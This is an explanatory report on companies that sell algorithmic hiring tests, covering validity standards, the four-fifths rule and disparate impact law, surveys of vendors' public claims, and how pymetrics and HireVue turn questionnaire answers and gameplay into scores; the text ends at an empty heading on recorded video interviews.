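# Companies that sell algorithmic hiring tests: questionnaires, video interviews and games

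## What these tests are, where they sit in hiring, and how they are judged

Employers buy algorithmic hiring tests from outside companies to score job applicants before a recruiter looks at them. A candidate may fill in a questionnaire, record answers to interview questions on a webcam, or play a few short computer games. Software converts the responses into a score, which the employer uses to decide whom to interview. One reason employers want these tests is the number of applicants. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research, reports that the average job posting draws more than 100 candidates.

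*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) traces applicant testing to the Chinese civil service examinations of thousands of years ago. In the early 1900s, the idea that a test could reveal innate mental ability took hold in Western universities and industry. The US government tested soldiers in both world wars, and private employers widely adopted such tests after 1945. Since cognitive tests came into general use, they have put minority applicants at a disadvantage, often even though minority candidates perform about as well on the job as white candidates. Many of today's vendors employ data scientists alongside industrial-organisational psychologists, whose profession developed around the older tests.

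### Where the tests sit in hiring

Hiring has four stages, which overlap in practice. In sourcing, the employer gathers a pool of candidates. In screening, it cuts the pool down to the people it will interview. Interviewing comes third, and in selection the employer decides who receives an offer. Algorithmic tests belong to screening. Recorded video interviews do too, because the candidate talks only to a camera and the employer uses the result to decide whether to hold a live interview. Fabris and colleagues count interviews as part of selection and add a stage after hiring, evaluation, because records of who stayed and who performed well become data for building the next tests.

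The assessment vendor builds the test and sells it to the employer, who chooses how much weight the score carries and makes the hiring decision. The candidate takes the test for free and has no say in which vendor the employer picked. A candidate who thinks the test is bad can only decline to apply. Candidates also tend to know the least about the test of the three parties. *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring*, a Brookings policy brief by two of the researchers behind the 2019 review, points out that applicants may not know how an employer is evaluating them, and so may have no reason to suspect a discriminatory test.

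Job boards and CV-scoring software are different products from hiring tests. A job board or marketplace, such as Monster.com or Upwork, brings employers and candidates together at the sourcing stage but does not test candidates. CV-scoring software works on a document that the candidate has already written, whereas a test makes the candidate produce something new under conditions that the vendor sets. The software may add points for the phrase "product manager" because successful employees tended to use it in their CVs. Employers use such software for sourcing and sometimes for screening, so the stage alone does not distinguish it from a test. An applicant can reread a CV and guess what counted against it, but has much less to go on when reaction times in a game went into an estimate of "decisiveness".

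Raghavan and colleagues also left out coding exercises that only check whether the candidate's answer is correct, because nothing in them predicts anything.

### The three formats

A question-based assessment consists of written questions or statements. In a personality questionnaire, the candidate might see the statement "I finish what I start" and mark how far it applies. A situational judgment test describes a situation at work, such as a customer demanding a refund that company policy forbids, and asks the candidate to choose or rank possible responses. Some employers' questionnaires only ask whether candidates meet requirements, such as having a driving licence, which makes them filters more than tests.

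In an automated video interview, the candidate sees a question and their own webcam picture on the screen, but no interviewer. They record an answer, and software scores it afterwards. Depending on the vendor, the software may use the candidate's words, tone of voice or facial expressions. An AI interviewer conducts a spoken or written interview and asks follow-up questions based on the answers. In 2025, Fabris and colleagues described hiring chatbots as programs that asked basic screening questions and booked appointments, though they expected large language models to widen that role.

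Game-based assessments score how a candidate plays short computer games, often on a phone. The candidate might pump up a balloon, earning a little with each pump and losing it all if the balloon bursts. Some vendors turn the record of play into scores for named traits. Others measure how closely the candidate's play resembles that of people the employer already likes, such as current staff.

Many vendors sell more than one format. They also differ in how far they fit a test to the buyer, and Raghavan and colleagues use three labels for this:

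- A custom test draws on the employer's own employee data. Current staff might take the test, for example, and the vendor then fits a scoring model that separates the stronger performers from the rest.
- For a semi-custom test the vendor adjusts the assessment to the job without such data, for instance after asking managers which traits the work demands.
- A pre-built test is the same for every buyer.

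A custom test comes closest to the actual job, but it also carries over the employer's past decisions. A company that has never hired from a historically Black college has no data on how those graduates perform. The target variable, the outcome that the scoring model learns to predict, can also introduce bias. If that outcome is a biased manager's performance reviews, a model can predict the reviews accurately and reproduce the bias. Pre-built tests don't depend on a single employer's history, but the evidence for them comes from other workplaces. According to the Brookings paper, a model that predicts well in a city may not do so in a rural area.

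### Validity: does the score relate to the job?

People judge these tests by whether the scores relate to the job and whether the employer ends up rejecting one group far more often than another. The standard American text on both questions is the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Four federal agencies issued it, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against job discrimination. The agencies accept three kinds of evidence that a test is valid.

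Criterion validity is a statistical link between test scores and a job outcome. A vendor might show that salespeople who scored higher on its test went on to sell more. The usual measure is a correlation, which is 0 when scores and outcomes are unrelated and 1 when they rise together in an exact straight line. A vendor can test applicants and wait to see how the hired ones perform (a predictive study), or test current employees whose performance the employer already knows (a concurrent study). A concurrent study is quicker, but current employees may differ from applicants, partly because they have learned on the job.

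Under the EEOC's Guidelines, the link between test scores and job performance should normally be strong enough that chance would produce it no more than one time in twenty. There is no minimum correlation, so a weak link can meet the standard if the sample is large. In a sample of 2,000 employees, a correlation of 0.05 is enough, although a test with that correlation accounts for only a quarter of one per cent of the variation in performance. The agencies reserved close review for tests that combine a large sample, a low correlation and a large adverse impact. They also cautioned against choosing the best statistical weights in one sample and then reporting how well they work in the same sample, which inflates the result. That warning applies well to machine learning, since a model with many inputs can fit many chance patterns. Checking the model on people whose data played no part in building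 it addresses this problem.

Content validity means that the test is a sample of the work itself, such as a coding exercise for a programmer. The Guidelines rule out this kind of evidence for tests of traits such as intelligence, personality, judgment and leadership, so a vendor cannot defend a personality questionnaire, or a game that is supposed to measure decisiveness, by pointing to how relevant it looks to the job. Situational judgment tests fall somewhere in between. A vendor has a better case if it presents the scenes as samples of the job than if it claims to measure "judgment" in general.

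Construct validity concerns an underlying characteristic, such as grit. A vendor that sells a game as a measure of grit has to show both that the game measures grit and that grit matters for success in the job.

### Adverse impact and the four-fifths rule

Adverse impact is a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whatever the employer intended. The federal rule of thumb for spotting it compares selection rates. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women take a test, and that 50 of the men and 40 of the women advance. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher:

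0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The test in the example narrowly meets this threshold, but if 39 women had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.78. When there are several racial groups, the employer divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate.

The rule is rough, and the agencies allowed for exceptions in both directions. If five of ten men and three of ten women advance, the ratio is 0.6, but this is weak evidence of adverse impact because one more successful woman would raise it to 0.8. If 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women advance, the ratio is 0.9, well above the threshold, but the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The agencies may treat it as adverse impact if it also matters in practice.

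The ratio also depends on where the employer sets the pass mark. If 90 of 100 men and 80 of 100 women pass, the ratio is 0.89. If the employer raises the mark so that 20 men and 10 women pass, the gap is still ten percentage points but the ratio falls to 0.5. An impact ratio therefore describes one employer's use of a test on one pool of applicants, and a vendor cannot promise every buyer the same ratio. The Guidelines cover race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, but not age or disability, which come under other statutes.

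A ratio below 0.8 does not make a test unlawful. The Supreme Court laid the ground for such cases in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The employer there had required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test, neither of which had a significant relation to performance in the jobs, and both requirements fell more heavily on Black applicants and employees. Congress wrote the procedure into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991. Lawyers call this a disparate impact case. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, describes its three steps in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026):

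1. The person suing shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer then has to show that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

For example, an employer whose test has an impact ratio of 0.6 can defend it with a sound study showing that scores predict sales. But the employer loses if the other side identifies a test that predicts sales just as well with a ratio of 0.9 and the employer refuses to switch.

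For the third step, finding an alternative used to mean commissioning and trying out another test. With software, a vendor can now remove the inputs that contribute most to the disparity, rebuild the model and see how much accuracy it loses. The Brookings paper reports that the loss is often very small, and suggests that this could put legal pressure on employers to use such vendors.

Under the Guidelines, an employer needs a validity study only if a test has an adverse impact. A vendor that keeps the impact ratio above 0.8 can therefore spare its customers from having to show that the test works, and the Brookings paper found that many vendors do this. But a model could pass the same share of two groups while predicting performance perfectly for one and no better than chance for the other. The impact ratio would not reveal this problem, which researchers call differential validity.

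On 9 June 2026 the federal Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal results regardless of intent, which pushes employers towards decisions based on race. The office would keep the three steps but interpret them more favourably to employers. It would presume that aptitude tests are job-related, and an employer would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The office also objected to the paperwork, counting 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study.

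The opinion does not have the force of law, as the law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), and employers can still face liability. Private plaintiffs can still sue, an employment lawyer told the human resources association SHRM in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. The EEOC may soon rescind the Guidelines, as its proposal to do so has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Rescission would leave the three steps in place because they are in the statute, but the four-fifths rule, which is not, would lose its main basis in federal regulation.

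## Reviews of vendors' public claims: how many sell each format

In April 2019 Raghavan and colleagues checked the websites of 18 assessment vendors to see what each one sold. Eleven offered questionnaires, six video interviews and six games. Nobody appears to have repeated the count, so it is still the best one available. But it is more than seven years old, and it covers start-ups much better than it covers older test publishers.

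### From 322 companies to 18

The researchers started with a list of the 300 best-funded recruiting start-ups from Crunchbase, a database of companies and the money they have raised. They added 22 companies from two reports on hiring technology. One was by the advisory firm RedThread Research. The other was *Help Wanted* by Rieke and Bogen (2018), written for Upturn, a research group that works on technology and civil rights.

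Of these 322 companies, 39 had no website in English, which left 283. Most of those did something other than assess applicants at the screening stage, such as running a job board, and removing them left 45. The researchers then dropped 22 more. Some of these sold products that made no predictions and only checked whether code worked or applied fixed rules, while others collected information about candidates from elsewhere without testing them. Five more vendors published too little to classify, leaving 18.

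For each vendor, the researchers looked for the type of test, the outcome it was meant to predict, the data behind it, the evidence that it worked and any promises about bias. They followed every internal link, downloaded the white papers and watched the webinars. They wanted to know what vendors disclose publicly, so they did not ask for sales demonstrations.

Most of the vendors were small, with 14 having 50 or fewer employees. Nine of all the vendors were American, and the others came from Canada, Britain, Australia, Israel, Singapore and Estonia. HireVue, a Utah company best known for video interviews, was the largest, with 251 to 500 employees and $93 million in funding. Pymetrics, a New York company that sells games, had raised $56.6 million. Together the two had raised about twice as much as the 14 other vendors with known funding combined.

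### Which vendors sold which formats

The totals for the three formats add up to more than 18 because some vendors sold several. The published table of vendors makes it possible to separate them:

| Formats sold | Number | Vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 6 | Good&Co, impress.ai, Koru, PredictiveHire, Teamscope, ThriveMap |
| Video only | 3 | Knockri, myInterview, Yobs |
| Games only | 2 | pymetrics, Scoutible |
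| Games and questions | 3 | Assessment Innovation, Harver, Plum.io |
| Questions and video | 1 | LaunchPad Recruits |
| Phone and video | 1 | 8 and Above |
| Virtual reality | 1 | ActiView |
| Games, questions and video | 1 | HireVue |

Twelve of the 18 vendors specialised in one kind of test. Four of the six companies that sold games also sold questionnaires or something similar. Video interviews were more often sold separately. Only LaunchPad Recruits and HireVue combined them with questions, and only HireVue combined them with games.

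The categories are broad. The researchers did not count personality tests and situational judgment tests separately, and "video" includes both recorded answers to set questions and freer "video résumés" in which candidates describe their strengths. The company 8 and Above, for example, produced a profile of more than 60 traits from a 30-second video cover letter.

Fifteen vendors adapted their tests to the buyer, and the researchers could not tell whether the other three did. Eight of the fifteen built custom tests from the employer's data. The other seven offered semi-custom tests, which typically used a formula to combine a candidate's scores on several competencies into one "fit" score. Good&Co, HireVue and Teamscope also sold pre-built tests, but the table lists no vendor that sold only pre-built tests.

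Vendors of custom tests generally let the employer choose the target variable, such as performance reviews, sales figures or how long people stayed. Two employers that buy from the same vendor can therefore get models that predict different things. A candidate who learns that a company uses pymetrics can expect games but won't know what the employer is using them to predict. Employers may also choose a target for convenience, since many companies keep poor records of how well their employees perform.

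Good&Co and Teamscope offered to find candidates who would fit a particular team. Raghavan and colleagues point out that every team could then have its own model, and ask how anyone would check so many small models for bias.

### What the vendors published about their tests

The table below groups the same 18 vendors by format and shows how much each group disclosed. A vendor that sold two formats appears in both rows. The rows and totals exclude ActiView, whose test uses virtual reality.

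| Format | Vendors | Used the employer's data | Published anything on validation | Discussed adverse impact or compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 11 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Video | 6 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Games | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

These numbers are too small for fine comparisons, but none of the six video vendors had any validation information on its website. One of them, HireVue, nevertheless advertised "a highly valid, bias-mitigated assessment".

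Across all formats, 13 of the 18 vendors published nothing about validation. ActiView and Plum.io said only that they had validated their tests. Koru gave some description of its process, and pymetrics offered a small case study. Good&Co did much better, publishing fairly rigorous studies of its personality measures and a detailed breakdown of scores by demographic group. However, it published nothing comparable for the algorithm that employers would have relied on, which used those measures to recommend candidates for "culture fit".

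A vendor may show some studies only to customers, so a blank in the table does not prove that nobody tested the product. But industry analyst Josh Bersin described a similar pattern to SHRM, saying that most of the vendor studies he had seen checked for discrimination and very few examined whether the tools predicted job performance.

Vendors of games and video interviews could cite academic research that links behaviour in those formats to personality or job outcomes. Raghavan and colleagues accept that the research shows such tests can contain useful information, but object that it doesn't validate any particular product. They also object that a model may rely on a pattern nobody can explain, such as a link between the rhythm of a candidate's voice and performance at work. Such a correlation may not hold at another employer or a few years later.

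All but three of the 18 vendors (Harver, impress.ai and Scoutible) mentioned bias, though sometimes they meant the prejudices of human recruiters, which their product would supposedly avoid. Only seven discussed adverse impact or legal compliance in relation to their own tests, and three of those (HireVue, pymetrics and PredictiveHire) named the four-fifths rule.

Some of the claims were hard to test. PredictiveHire's website stated that "AI bias is testable, hence fixable." Knockri called its AI unbiased because its database was so broad that it contained no benchmark of an ideal candidate. Koru claimed more definitely that its test "does not show bias against women or minority respondents" in any panel since 2015. A table in the review attributes this sentence to pymetrics, but the main text attributes it to Koru and cites a Koru white paper, so the table is almost certainly wrong.

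### Why vendors aim at the four-fifths rule

Every vendor that made a concrete claim about fairness meant that its test would select different groups at similar rates and so comply with the four-fifths rule. Psychologists who specialise in hiring tests use a different standard. Under the American Psychological Association's principles for such tests, a test is biased if its predictions are systematically too high or too low for one group, and fairness does not require equal outcomes. Many vendors employ these psychologists, so it is unclear why the vendors prefer the four-fifths rule.

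Raghavan and colleagues look to the law for an explanation. Under Title VII, employers are responsible for their hiring decisions even when another company built the test, so vendors have a commercial reason to offer tests that will not get their customers sued. A vendor could focus on showing that its test is valid, which would help customers defend themselves in court, but keeping selection rates similar across groups makes it hard to bring a case in the first place, which will appeal to cautious employers.

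With this approach, the employer also doesn't need the validity study that the Guidelines would otherwise require. Customers may still ask for evidence that the test identifies good employees, but for business rather than legal reasons.

The researchers' other explanation is that a vendor protects its customer from a legal argument if it has already looked for an equally effective test with less disparate impact. In the last step of a disparate impact case, someone suing the employer can point to such a test.

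The researchers inferred these possible motives from the legal incentives, and no vendor in the review has publicly confirmed them. The danger was also still hypothetical, as the Brookings paper's authors knew of no legal challenge to an algorithmic hiring test at the time. *Help Wanted* contains another hint of legal caution, though. Most of the custom tests that Rieke and Bogen examined did not update themselves as new candidates came through, and they suspected that the federal guidance on validation was the reason.

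If the EEOC rescinds the Guidelines, employers will lose the federal rule that excuses them from a validity study, but the risk of a lawsuit will still give vendors a reason to keep selection rates close together.

A vendor's promise to meet the four-fifths rule may not hold for the way an employer uses the test. Many tests produce a score or a ranking, so the vendor has to choose a cut-off before it can calculate the ratio of groups' pass rates. An employer might ignore that cut-off and invite candidates from the top of the list until the interview slots are full. Rieke and Bogen give the example of Black and white candidates who pass at equal rates, though the Black candidates have slightly lower average scores. The impact ratio is 1, but recruiters who start with the highest scores will tend to reach the Black candidates later.

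A vendor also cannot check the rule for groups it has no data on, and employers rarely ask applicants about their sexual orientation, for example. Rieke and Bogen found no vendor that appeared to test for adverse impact by religion, national origin, disability or sexual orientation. National origin is one of the characteristics the Guidelines cover.

### The same claims in Britain

The four-fifths rule is American, but vendors sell their tests abroad. Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards (2019), in *What does it mean to 'solve' the problem of discrimination in hiring?*, examined three products that British employers used: HireVue, pymetrics and Applied, a British hiring platform. They chose companies that claimed to tackle discrimination and published enough for an outsider to assess the claim. The vendors of the other British systems they considered either made no such claim or disclosed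 too little, which the researchers regarded as a finding in itself. They drew on patents, white papers, recorded seminars and code that pymetrics had released for checking its models, which gave them more technical detail than vendors' websites usually provide.

Pymetrics published the most evidence, in a patent that compares scores across four age bands, two genders and eight racial categories. Some of the games produced different scores by age or gender, but none did by ethnicity. The company found no statistically significant difference between any of the groups in the final suitability score. However, it did the testing itself, and a result that is not significant can also mean that the sample was too small to reveal a difference. HireVue's patent describes a way to build fairness into model training, but the researchers found no results showing how well it worked.

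Neither company's published tests covered social class or disability, and each test covered only one characteristic at a time. Pymetrics, for example, compared racial groups with each other but did not compare Hispanic women with white men, so its tests could miss a disadvantage that affects only one combination of sex and race.

Applied instead sells software meant to reduce discrimination, in which human reviewers rather than an algorithm evaluate the candidates. The platform removes identifying details from applications, splits each application into separate answers, and recommends that several people score the answers in random order. Charts show the employer at which stage each group drops out. The platform also includes a test of numerical and problem-solving skills.

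Both American companies checked their models against the four-fifths rule, but Applied did not. British law has no such rule. Under the Equality Act 2010, a tribunal can compare the proportion of people with a protected characteristic whom a practice disadvantages with the proportion of other people it disadvantages. The official code of practice sets no threshold, and the significance of a gap depends on the context, including the number of people involved. An employer can justify the practice as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, though saving money alone is not enough. So a British employer cannot tell from a vendor's assurance that a test meets the four-fifths rule whether using it is lawful. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues doubt that anyone could program a concept as open-ended as proportionality into a hiring tool.

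Under the European data protection rules that then applied in Britain, people had a right to object to important decisions that a computer made about them without human involvement. The researchers argued that a fully automated hiring test might even be illegal. But they conceded that employers seemed to make very few hiring decisions this way, and that nobody knew how much human involvement was enough to escape the rule.

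More broadly, the researchers worried that American software was bringing American ideas of discrimination into British workplaces. Raghavan and colleagues' published list has nine American vendors out of 18, but the researchers cite their work as showing that most such systems come from the United States. The worry does not depend on an American majority, since the two best-funded companies on the list were American and both had British customers.

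### How far to trust the 2019 count

The review started from Crunchbase, and 15 of its 18 vendors came from that site's list of start-ups, ranked by money raised. An established test publisher funded by its sales has no reason to appear on such a list, and SHL, one of the best-known publishers, is not among the 18. The older publishers built their business on written tests, so the review probably understates how common question-based assessments were, but its data can't be used to measure by how much.

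A count of companies also differs from a count of tests or candidates. HireVue adds one to the video total, and so does myInterview, which had no more than ten employees. This would be true even if HireVue tested a hundred times as many people as myInterview.

The sample probably looked more open than the industry was, because it excluded five vendors that published too little to classify. Even so, most of the remaining vendors published nothing about validation.

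Reviewers can disagree about what a vendor sells. Raghavan and colleagues list Koru's test as semi-custom, but Rieke and Bogen, writing four months earlier, describe a custom product. They say Koru gave its questionnaire to the employer's existing staff, then compared their answers with performance reviews, promotions or sales to find the traits that distinguished the best performers. Koru may have changed its product, or the two teams may have relied on different descriptions of it. If Rieke and Bogen were right, nine of the 18 vendors, not eight, used employers' data.

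The two reports also classify HireVue's recorded interviews differently. Raghavan and colleagues count them as screening, while Rieke and Bogen's Upturn report puts them under interviewing. A researcher who used Upturn's categories and counted only screening products could miss video interviews altogether.

Rieke and Bogen selected the products in *Help Wanted* to illustrate notable features and asked readers to treat them as "archetypes", so the report cannot be used as a second count of how many vendors sell each format. They learned more about how employers used the scores by going to industry conferences and studying product documentation and interfaces. Vendors often stressed that people made the final hiring decisions, but pymetrics automatically rejected candidates who fell below the employer's threshold for a role, and could redirect them to other jobs. HireVue also let employers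 reject low scorers automatically. Rieke and Bogen did not try to establish which employers used which tools, because a company can combine several vendors' products behind one application page and use different tests for different jobs.

Vendors may not fully understand their own products. Raghavan and colleagues note that video vendors often bought facial analysis from specialist suppliers such as Affectiva and lacked the means or access to audit it thoroughly. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes this as a general problem. One company may supply the software that reads applications, another the model that ranks them, and the employer then sets the cut-off. Each part might pass a bias check on its own while the combination disadvantages a group, and even an accurate vendor website describes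 only that vendor's part of the system.

Products have also changed since 2019. HireVue then analysed facial expressions as well as speech, but it has dropped the facial analysis and its AI now assesses only spoken language, according to The Cavalier Daily's *U.Va.’s Sloane Lab explores how AI is used in the hiring process* (2025). The company would still count as a video vendor despite this change.

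### Newer and larger databases

The closest thing to a successor is the Talent Acquisition and Recruiting AI Index, or TARAI, which a team at the University of Virginia launched in November 2025. Simpson, Ermovick and Sloane (2025), in *Human Resource Management and AI*, describe how they collected the names of 1,069 exhibitors at a large annual conference on human resources technology in Las Vegas, covering 2021 to 2024, and identified 450 recruiting products. They compared these with the products mentioned in a set of more than 100 interviews, mostly with recruiters. The index includes the 113 products that appeared in both sources or repeatedly in one.

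This is a better way to find the products recruiters use than ranking start-ups by funding, because it can include long-established companies as easily as new ones. But TARAI covers all of recruiting, from job advertisements to background checks, and its published results don't include a count of products that use questionnaires, video interviews or games. Its categories wouldn't produce one either, because the team sorted products by hiring stage. Their examples for the interviewing stage are HireVue and Calendly, which schedules meetings.

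They also sorted products by how the AI affects a candidate's chances. Some products eliminate people who fail to meet set requirements, some assess skills, and some rank the remaining candidates. The examples of skills assessment are mainly technical tests such as CodeSignal and HackerEarth. Raghavan and colleagues excluded such tests when they only checked for correct answers, so the 113 products cannot be compared with the 18 vendors to measure market growth.

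Like the 2019 researchers, Simpson and colleagues relied on product websites for their descriptions and found the same vagueness. Companies used "AI" for everything from a fixed question about a driving licence to a model that ranks applicants. Many vendors treated bias as a failing of human recruiters that technology would correct. To help buyers, the team rated how clearly each company explained what its AI was for and how it worked.

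One of their workshops showed that a website can mislead even people who study it closely. An HR manager was puzzled that the database listed ADP, a large supplier of payroll and personnel software, as having no AI, because the manager used ADP's AI to write job descriptions and filter applicants. The researchers checked again and found that they had mistaken ADP's own candidate-ranking tool for another company's add-on. They corrected the error because a customer happened to be in the room. Raghavan and colleagues worked from websites alone and had no comparable check on their 18 entries.

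Sharma and Molamohammadi give the largest recent figure, putting the number of commercial AI tools for human resources at more than 250. The tools range from software that writes job descriptions to systems that predict which employees will leave. Sharma and Molamohammadi list game-based tests and video interviews among the uses but do not give the number of tools for each.

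## How each format turns behaviour into a score: vendors' technical documents

Vendors rarely explain on their websites how they score their tests. Patents, model explanations and papers by vendors' scientists give more detail, but most of the public material concerns two companies, HireVue and Pymetrics. HireVue sells all three formats and has hosted more than 40 million video interviews and over 200 million assessments, according to its *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025). Pymetrics let one team of researchers read its source code in 2020 and gave another team four years of its records. Other vendors of games and video interviews may score them differently. Questionnaires are easier to generalise about, because their scoring mostly follows methods that psychologists developed long before either company existed.

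### Questions

Many personality questionnaires use a rating scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). When agreeing with a statement indicates less of the trait, the software reverses the number. On a diligence scale, for example, a 2 for "I leave things to the last minute" becomes a 4. The software averages the answers for each trait and compares the result with a norm group, a large set of people who took the test earlier. Against a norm group with a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a candidate who averages 4 is one standard deviation above the mean, which is about the 84th percentile if the scores follow a bell curve.

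Candidates can easily see which end of the scale an employer would prefer. Forced-choice tests make this harder by having candidates choose between two equally flattering statements about themselves, such as "I finish what I start" and "I stay calm under pressure". The simplest scoring method adds a point to the trait that the chosen statement describes. Every candidate then has the same total, so an employer can tell whether someone is more diligent than calm, but not whether they are more diligent than another applicant.

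To compare people, publishers can use a statistical model which assumes that a statement appeals more to candidates who have more of the trait it measures, and that candidates pick whichever statement appeals to them more. The software looks for the combination of trait levels that would make the candidate's choices most likely.

A situational judgment test has no obvious right answers, so someone has to write an answer key. One way is to ask experienced staff or psychologists how effective each response would be. For the customer who demands a refund against company policy, suppose the experts' average ratings out of 5 are:

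- 4.5 for offering store credit
- 3.5 for fetching a manager
- 2.5 for paying the refund anyway
- 1.5 for repeating the policy

A candidate who would fetch a manager scores 3.5. The publisher can also give the test to current employees and award the most points to the responses that better performers chose. This empirical key may capture something the experts missed, but in a small sample it will also capture chance patterns.

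HireVue's situational tests are part of its Virtual Job Tryout, which also covers work history, problem solving and work style. Industrial-organisational psychologists write the scoring rules, using job analyses, research and experts' weightings, and HireVue says that no AI evaluates the answers. The test is algorithmic only in that software applies the rules.

The formula behind a "fit" score gives each trait a weight for the job in question. Suppose a vendor decides that for a sales job persuasiveness should count for 0.5, diligence for 0.3 and calmness for 0.2. Two candidates have these percentile scores:

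| | Persuasiveness | Diligence | Calmness | Fit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 80 | 50 | 40 | 63 |
| Candidate B | 50 | 80 | 90 | 67 |

Candidate A's fit score is 0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 40 = 63, which is lower than B's. If the vendor had chosen weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, A would have scored 66 and B 64. The choice of weights can affect the ranking as much as the candidates' answers do.

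Raghavan and colleagues report that experts at Koru and Plum.io analysed each employer's job and decided which competencies mattered most. HireVue has partly automated this work. It trained models on more than 10,000 job descriptions to estimate how important each competency is to a job, and its software then recommends which tests to include. According to another version of the same HireVue document, OpenAI's reasoning models, with human oversight, also help match test content to jobs. AI can therefore affect a test's result even if no AI scores the answers.

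Some tests ask candidates to answer in their own words. Software has to turn the text into numbers before it can score it. A simple method measures features such as sentence length or the use of certain words. A language model produces a long list of numbers that reflects meaning, so "I calmed the customer down" and "I got him to stop shouting" get similar numbers even though they share almost no words. A second model, trained on answers that people have marked, converts the numbers into a score.

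HireVue's language tests also use models trained, by an outside supplier, on written and spoken responses that people had scored. The models assess features such as grammar, vocabulary and fluency, and place the candidate on the Common European Framework, the A1 to C2 scale that many language schools use.

### Games

A game can record every tap and its timing, so a few minutes of play produce many measurements. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, report that pymetrics derived its twelve core games from published psychological studies. Nobody wins or loses them, because the company is interested in how people play. The traits they are meant to measure include risk-taking, trust, altruism, processing speed and planning. Psychologists have standard laboratory tasks for several of these:

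- **Balloon task (risk-taking).** The player decides when to stop pumping. The software can record the average number of pumps on balloons that did not burst, and whether the player becomes more cautious after a burst.
- **Tower puzzle (planning).** The player moves coloured discs between pegs to match a pattern in as few moves as possible. The software counts the moves and times the pause before the first one.
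- **Money exchange (trust).** The player decides how much of a sum to send to a partner. The amount grows on the way, and the partner may or may not send some back. The software records how much the player risks.

Each pymetrics game produces one to ten measurements, or features, according to Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues. The code that Wilson and colleagues read had 64 features in all.

### How pymetrics turned gameplay into a recommendation

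The fullest account of the pymetrics method covers December 2018 to December 2022. It comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), for which Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained the company's records, and from an audit by Wilson and colleagues in the summer of 2020.

Pymetrics first surveyed the employer about the job and how it measured performance. The employer and a pymetrics analyst picked out at least 50 strong performers currently in that job, who then played the games and became the positive examples, or "in group". For negative examples, pymetrics used random profiles from its database, which by 2020 contained the gameplay of more than two million people. Wilson and colleagues add that this "out group" was supposed to approximate the people likely to apply.

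Pymetrics then cleaned the data. It adjusted for differences between playing on a phone and in a browser, and excluded players who had missed more than two games. It filled remaining gaps with the median for that measurement and pulled extreme values back to a set limit. Finally, it put all the measurements on a common scale, so that one in milliseconds would not outweigh one in pumps simply because its numbers were larger.

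The model was a support vector machine, which treats each player as a point in a space with one dimension per measurement and finds the boundary that best separates the two groups. When a candidate applied, the model gave their gameplay a score from 0 to 1. Candidates above 0.5 got a "recommend" and those below 0.5 got a "do not recommend". Some employers preferred three colour-coded bands or five tiers. Wilson and colleagues describe a typical arrangement with cut-offs at the 50th and 70th percentiles, where the top band was "highly recommended".

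A score of 0.5 therefore seems to mark the middle of some reference group. It doesn't mean an even chance of succeeding in the job. The reference group can't have been the applicants for the same position, because half of them would then have passed, but Bommasani and colleagues found that the models recommended 58.2% of applicants per position on average.

This method trains the model to recognise people who play like the employer's chosen staff. Job performance affects the model only through the employer's choice of whose gameplay to use. The training data include no sales figures or performance reviews, and the method does not compare strong employees with weak ones in the same job. Suppose that nearly all accountants at a firm, good and bad, are cautious in the balloon task, and people in general are less cautious. Caution then separates the in group from the out group, so the model will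 score cautious candidates higher, even though caution does not distinguish good accountants from bad ones. The model would still be useful to an employer who wants to know whether a candidate resembles accountants at all.

This differs from an older description of the product. The patent and seminar that Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues studied describe clustering software that looks for trait scores typical of an employer's top performers. For software developers, the traits included learning and delayed gratification. A recruiter can understand such a profile more easily than a boundary in 64 dimensions, but both are derived from the same chosen employees.

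### Reused gameplay and shared models

Pymetrics candidates played 12 or 16 games, depending on the position. The same 12 games were used for every position. The other four were probably the numerical and logical reasoning games that pymetrics was introducing around the time of the audit.

Pymetrics stored the results and reused them if the person applied for another position on its platform within 330 days. If someone played on 10 January while tired or distracted, those results would count in applications to every employer that used pymetrics until 6 December. Each employer's model could weigh the measurements differently, so the same gameplay might lead to a recommendation for one job but not for another.

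Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that served positions at more than one employer. Someone who applied to two positions that used the same model would get an identical score for both, though they might reasonably have expected separate evaluations.

### HireVue's games

HireVue scores its games by estimating how a candidate would have done on a conventional psychometric test. It trained a model to predict test scores from gameplay, using data from candidates who had both played a game and taken a conventional test.

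This gives the score a clearer meaning than resemblance to 50 employees, and HireVue doesn't need an employer's staff data to produce it. But it adds a step between the game and job performance. Suppose game scores correlate at 0.7 with the conventional test, and the test correlates at 0.3 with job performance. If the game is related to performance only through what the test measures, its correlation with performance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The correlation might be higher if the game also captures something relevant to performance that the test misses, but HireVue's training method isn't designed to capture it.

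### Recorded video interviews

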